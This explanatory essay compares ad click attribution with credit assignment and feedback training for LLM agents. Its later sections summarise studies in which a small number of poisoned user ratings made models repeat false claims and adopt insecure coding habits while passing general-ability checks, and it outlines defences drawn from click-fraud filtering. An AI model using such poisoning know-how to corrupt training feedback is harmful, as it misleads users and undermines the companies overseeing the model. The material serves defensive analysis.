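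### Hundreds of steps and one verdict

An agent takes many more steps to finish a task than a customer sees ads before buying. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a coding test in which agents averaged about 64 rounds of tool use and 131,000 tokens per task. The basic training methods give every token the same credit, much as the simplest advertising rule divides credit for a sale equally among all the ads the customer saw. If the task fails, a wrong command in the third round gets the same penalty as the dozens of sensible ones after it.

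Giving every step in a task equal credit eventually works, because harmful steps turn up more often in failed tasks than in successful ones. But if a habit lowers the success rate by one percentage point, detecting the effect in the final results takes about 38,000 tasks with the habit and 38,000 without it.

Replaying a task is the equivalent of withholding an ad. A company restores the files and programs to their state just before a step, lets the agent do something else, and compares how the two versions end. Zhang shows that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the step's effect if everything else stays the same. But detecting a 10-point effect from one step takes about 384 replays of each version, so testing all 64 rounds of a single task would take nearly 50,000 complete runs.

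Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and results may not even show whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent clears a cache in half of its tasks, depending on some condition that the log doesn't record, and every task succeeds. The same log is consistent with two cases. In the first, clearing the cache was essential whenever the agent did it and would have been harmless otherwise, so always clearing it raises success by 50 percentage points compared with never clearing it. In the second, clearing the cache was unnecessary whenever the agent did it and would have ruined the other tasks, so always clearing it lowers success by 50 points.

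Most recent methods estimate the credit for each step more cheaply:

- *TRACE* (2026) divides a task at each tool call and assigns credit for how the call changes what the agent knows.
- *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses information from the end of a task to revise its estimate of each step's value. It criticises the common practice of comparing every step with the average result expected at the start, because the agent's prospects change as it works.
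- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole task with credit for the single step. The mixture depends on how improbable the model's own choice was, which training has already recorded. The method had the highest average success rates among those compared in two simulated settings, household chores and online shopping, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights.

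Cursor uses a more direct method for its coding agent. When the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and carries on with hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. During training, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. As in the shopping study, the model with the hint acts as teacher to the model without it, but only for that turn. The usual reward for the whole task still applies.

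*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains how a related method turns feedback into credit for each token. The loss adds up, over the tokens, the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\;\big\|\;\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,f,\,y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the task, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the tokens so far, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the student gives the wrong tool a 30 per cent chance and the right tool 70 per cent, while the teacher gives them 2 per cent and 98 per cent, the gap is 0.58. Where the feedback doesn't change the probabilities, the gap is zero and the token gets no correction.

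These corrections depend on the model's own judgement. They show what it would have done with the hint, not whether the task would have ended better. Zhang treats all such estimates as proxies until someone checks them against real replays. As a practical compromise drawn from advertising, a company could replay a few hundred steps from different tasks and use the results to correct its cheaper estimates for the rest. This works only for tasks that the company can restore.

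### How far does an update reach?

When Google's 2013 click model trained on one search, it changed only the few hundred weights for the features present in that search. Suppose it trains on a search for boots with features $x$, and consider its prediction for another search with features $x'$. With a single learning rate $\eta$, the total behind the second prediction changes by

$$\eta\,(y-p)\sum_i x_i x'_i,$$

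and for yes-or-no features the sum is just the number of features that the two searches share. A search for cat food might share two very common ones, such as the country and the type of phone. With the separate rates from the earlier example, about 0.002 for common features, a click on the boots ad would raise a predicted click rate of 5 per cent for the cat food ad to 5.02 per cent.

In a neural network, the corresponding change in any output $f(x')$ is approximately

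$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell(x)\cdot\nabla f(x'),$$

where each gradient has an entry for every weight. Nearly all the weights of a language model contribute to both, so the product is rarely zero. This is partly why language models are useful. What a model learns from common tasks improves its work on rare ones, which helps with the shortage of payroll migrations. But mistakes can spread in the same way, and training on a stream of recent tasks can erode skills that the stream doesn't use.

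Evidence on forgetting from this kind of training is fairly encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method of training from feedback much like Cursor's hints and reports that it avoids catastrophic forgetting. This is probably because the teacher and student are the same model and agree about most tokens, so there is little to change. Many other methods add a penalty for moving far from an earlier version of the model.

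Unwanted behaviour that spreads is harder to notice. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of which rewarded false claims, for example about an invented animal. Afterwards the model chose the false claim in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93 per cent of open ones. Its score on a small test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent, so a release check based on general ability would have missed the change. The team had trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power, but this evidently doesn't confine the effect to a few topics.

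In another experiment, ratings from one artificial kind of conversation changed the model's answers to ordinary questions, and it chose the false claim about the animal 51 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. False facts mostly failed to spread to open questions, appearing in only 16 per cent of answers even when half of 10,000 examples promoted them. Insecure programming habits spread far more easily, and the model used one in 60 per cent of its solutions to open coding problems. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already knows how to do than to override its knowledge. If so, coding agents are particularly exposed, because most bad programming habits are already in their training data.

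A company can test each new version on work unrelated to what it has just learned, but under the same sample-size rule, 200 tasks for each kind of work would reliably reveal only a drop of at least about 14 percentage points from a 60 per cent success rate. Testing the old and new versions on the same tasks would let it detect somewhat smaller drops. The company could also train a separate set of added weights for each customer to stop one firm's bad habits from affecting the others, but each set would then have only that firm's few results to learn from.

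### Fake clicks and poisoned votes

People attack systems that learn from them when there is something to gain. Website owners click the ads on their own pages to collect the fee, shops click a rival's ads to use up its budget, and sellers buy fake reviews. Google says it runs more than 200 filters against such activity. Some immediately block clicks, such as those from a known bad address or from a site where one user clicks suspiciously often. Others monitor unusual traffic for days or weeks, until staff can decide whether it is genuine. Google suspends or closes the accounts of website owners who produce too much false traffic. According to Google's *About invalid traffic*, it also removes false clicks from advertisers' bills and campaign figures, or refunds the money if it finds them later. Language models now help review web pages and ad placements, and Google reports a 40 per cent reduction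 in invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive ways of showing ads, according to Search Engine Journal.

Advertisers provide a further check on clicks because they pay for each one, can see whether sales follow, and can dispute the bill. A thumbs-up lacks this check because nobody pays for it.

Honest data also protects a click model by diluting fake clicks. If an ad has had 500 clicks in 10,000 showings, 100 fake clicks raise its estimated click rate from 5 to 5.9 per cent. With ten times as much honest data, they raise it to only 5.1 per cent. Hillel and colleagues found that a language model doesn't get the same protection, because the effect of poisoned feedback depended mainly on the number of bad examples and hardly on their share. In tests on false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34 per cent of the time before the attack and 73 per cent of the time after training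 on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. They attribute this to the bad examples all pushing the model the same way, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to counteract them.

In most of these experiments the attacker was an ordinary user who could only write to the model and vote on its answers. The results come from small open models, and a second training method produced a much weaker effect, about 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions. Commercial systems may have protections that outsiders can't see. But a hundred examples is few for a product with millions of users, so a company can't rely on its size to protect it.

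Some of the defences against click fraud should also work for agents. A company can limit how much any one account contributes to training, look for groups of accounts that reward the same unusual behaviour, and have people review suspicious cases. An agent's feedback is harder to fake if it depends on whether code passes tests and stays in use, although an attacker could still set up a project and approve bad code there.

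These checks take time. Google sometimes needs several weeks to recognise a suspicious pattern, and in that time a company that releases a new agent every few hours could train many versions on false feedback. Refunding an advertiser corrects the bill, but it doesn't remove what a model has learned from false feedback. To remove that, the company would have to go back to weights saved before the attack and repeat the later training without the false examples, which would require a record of the feedback used for every later version.
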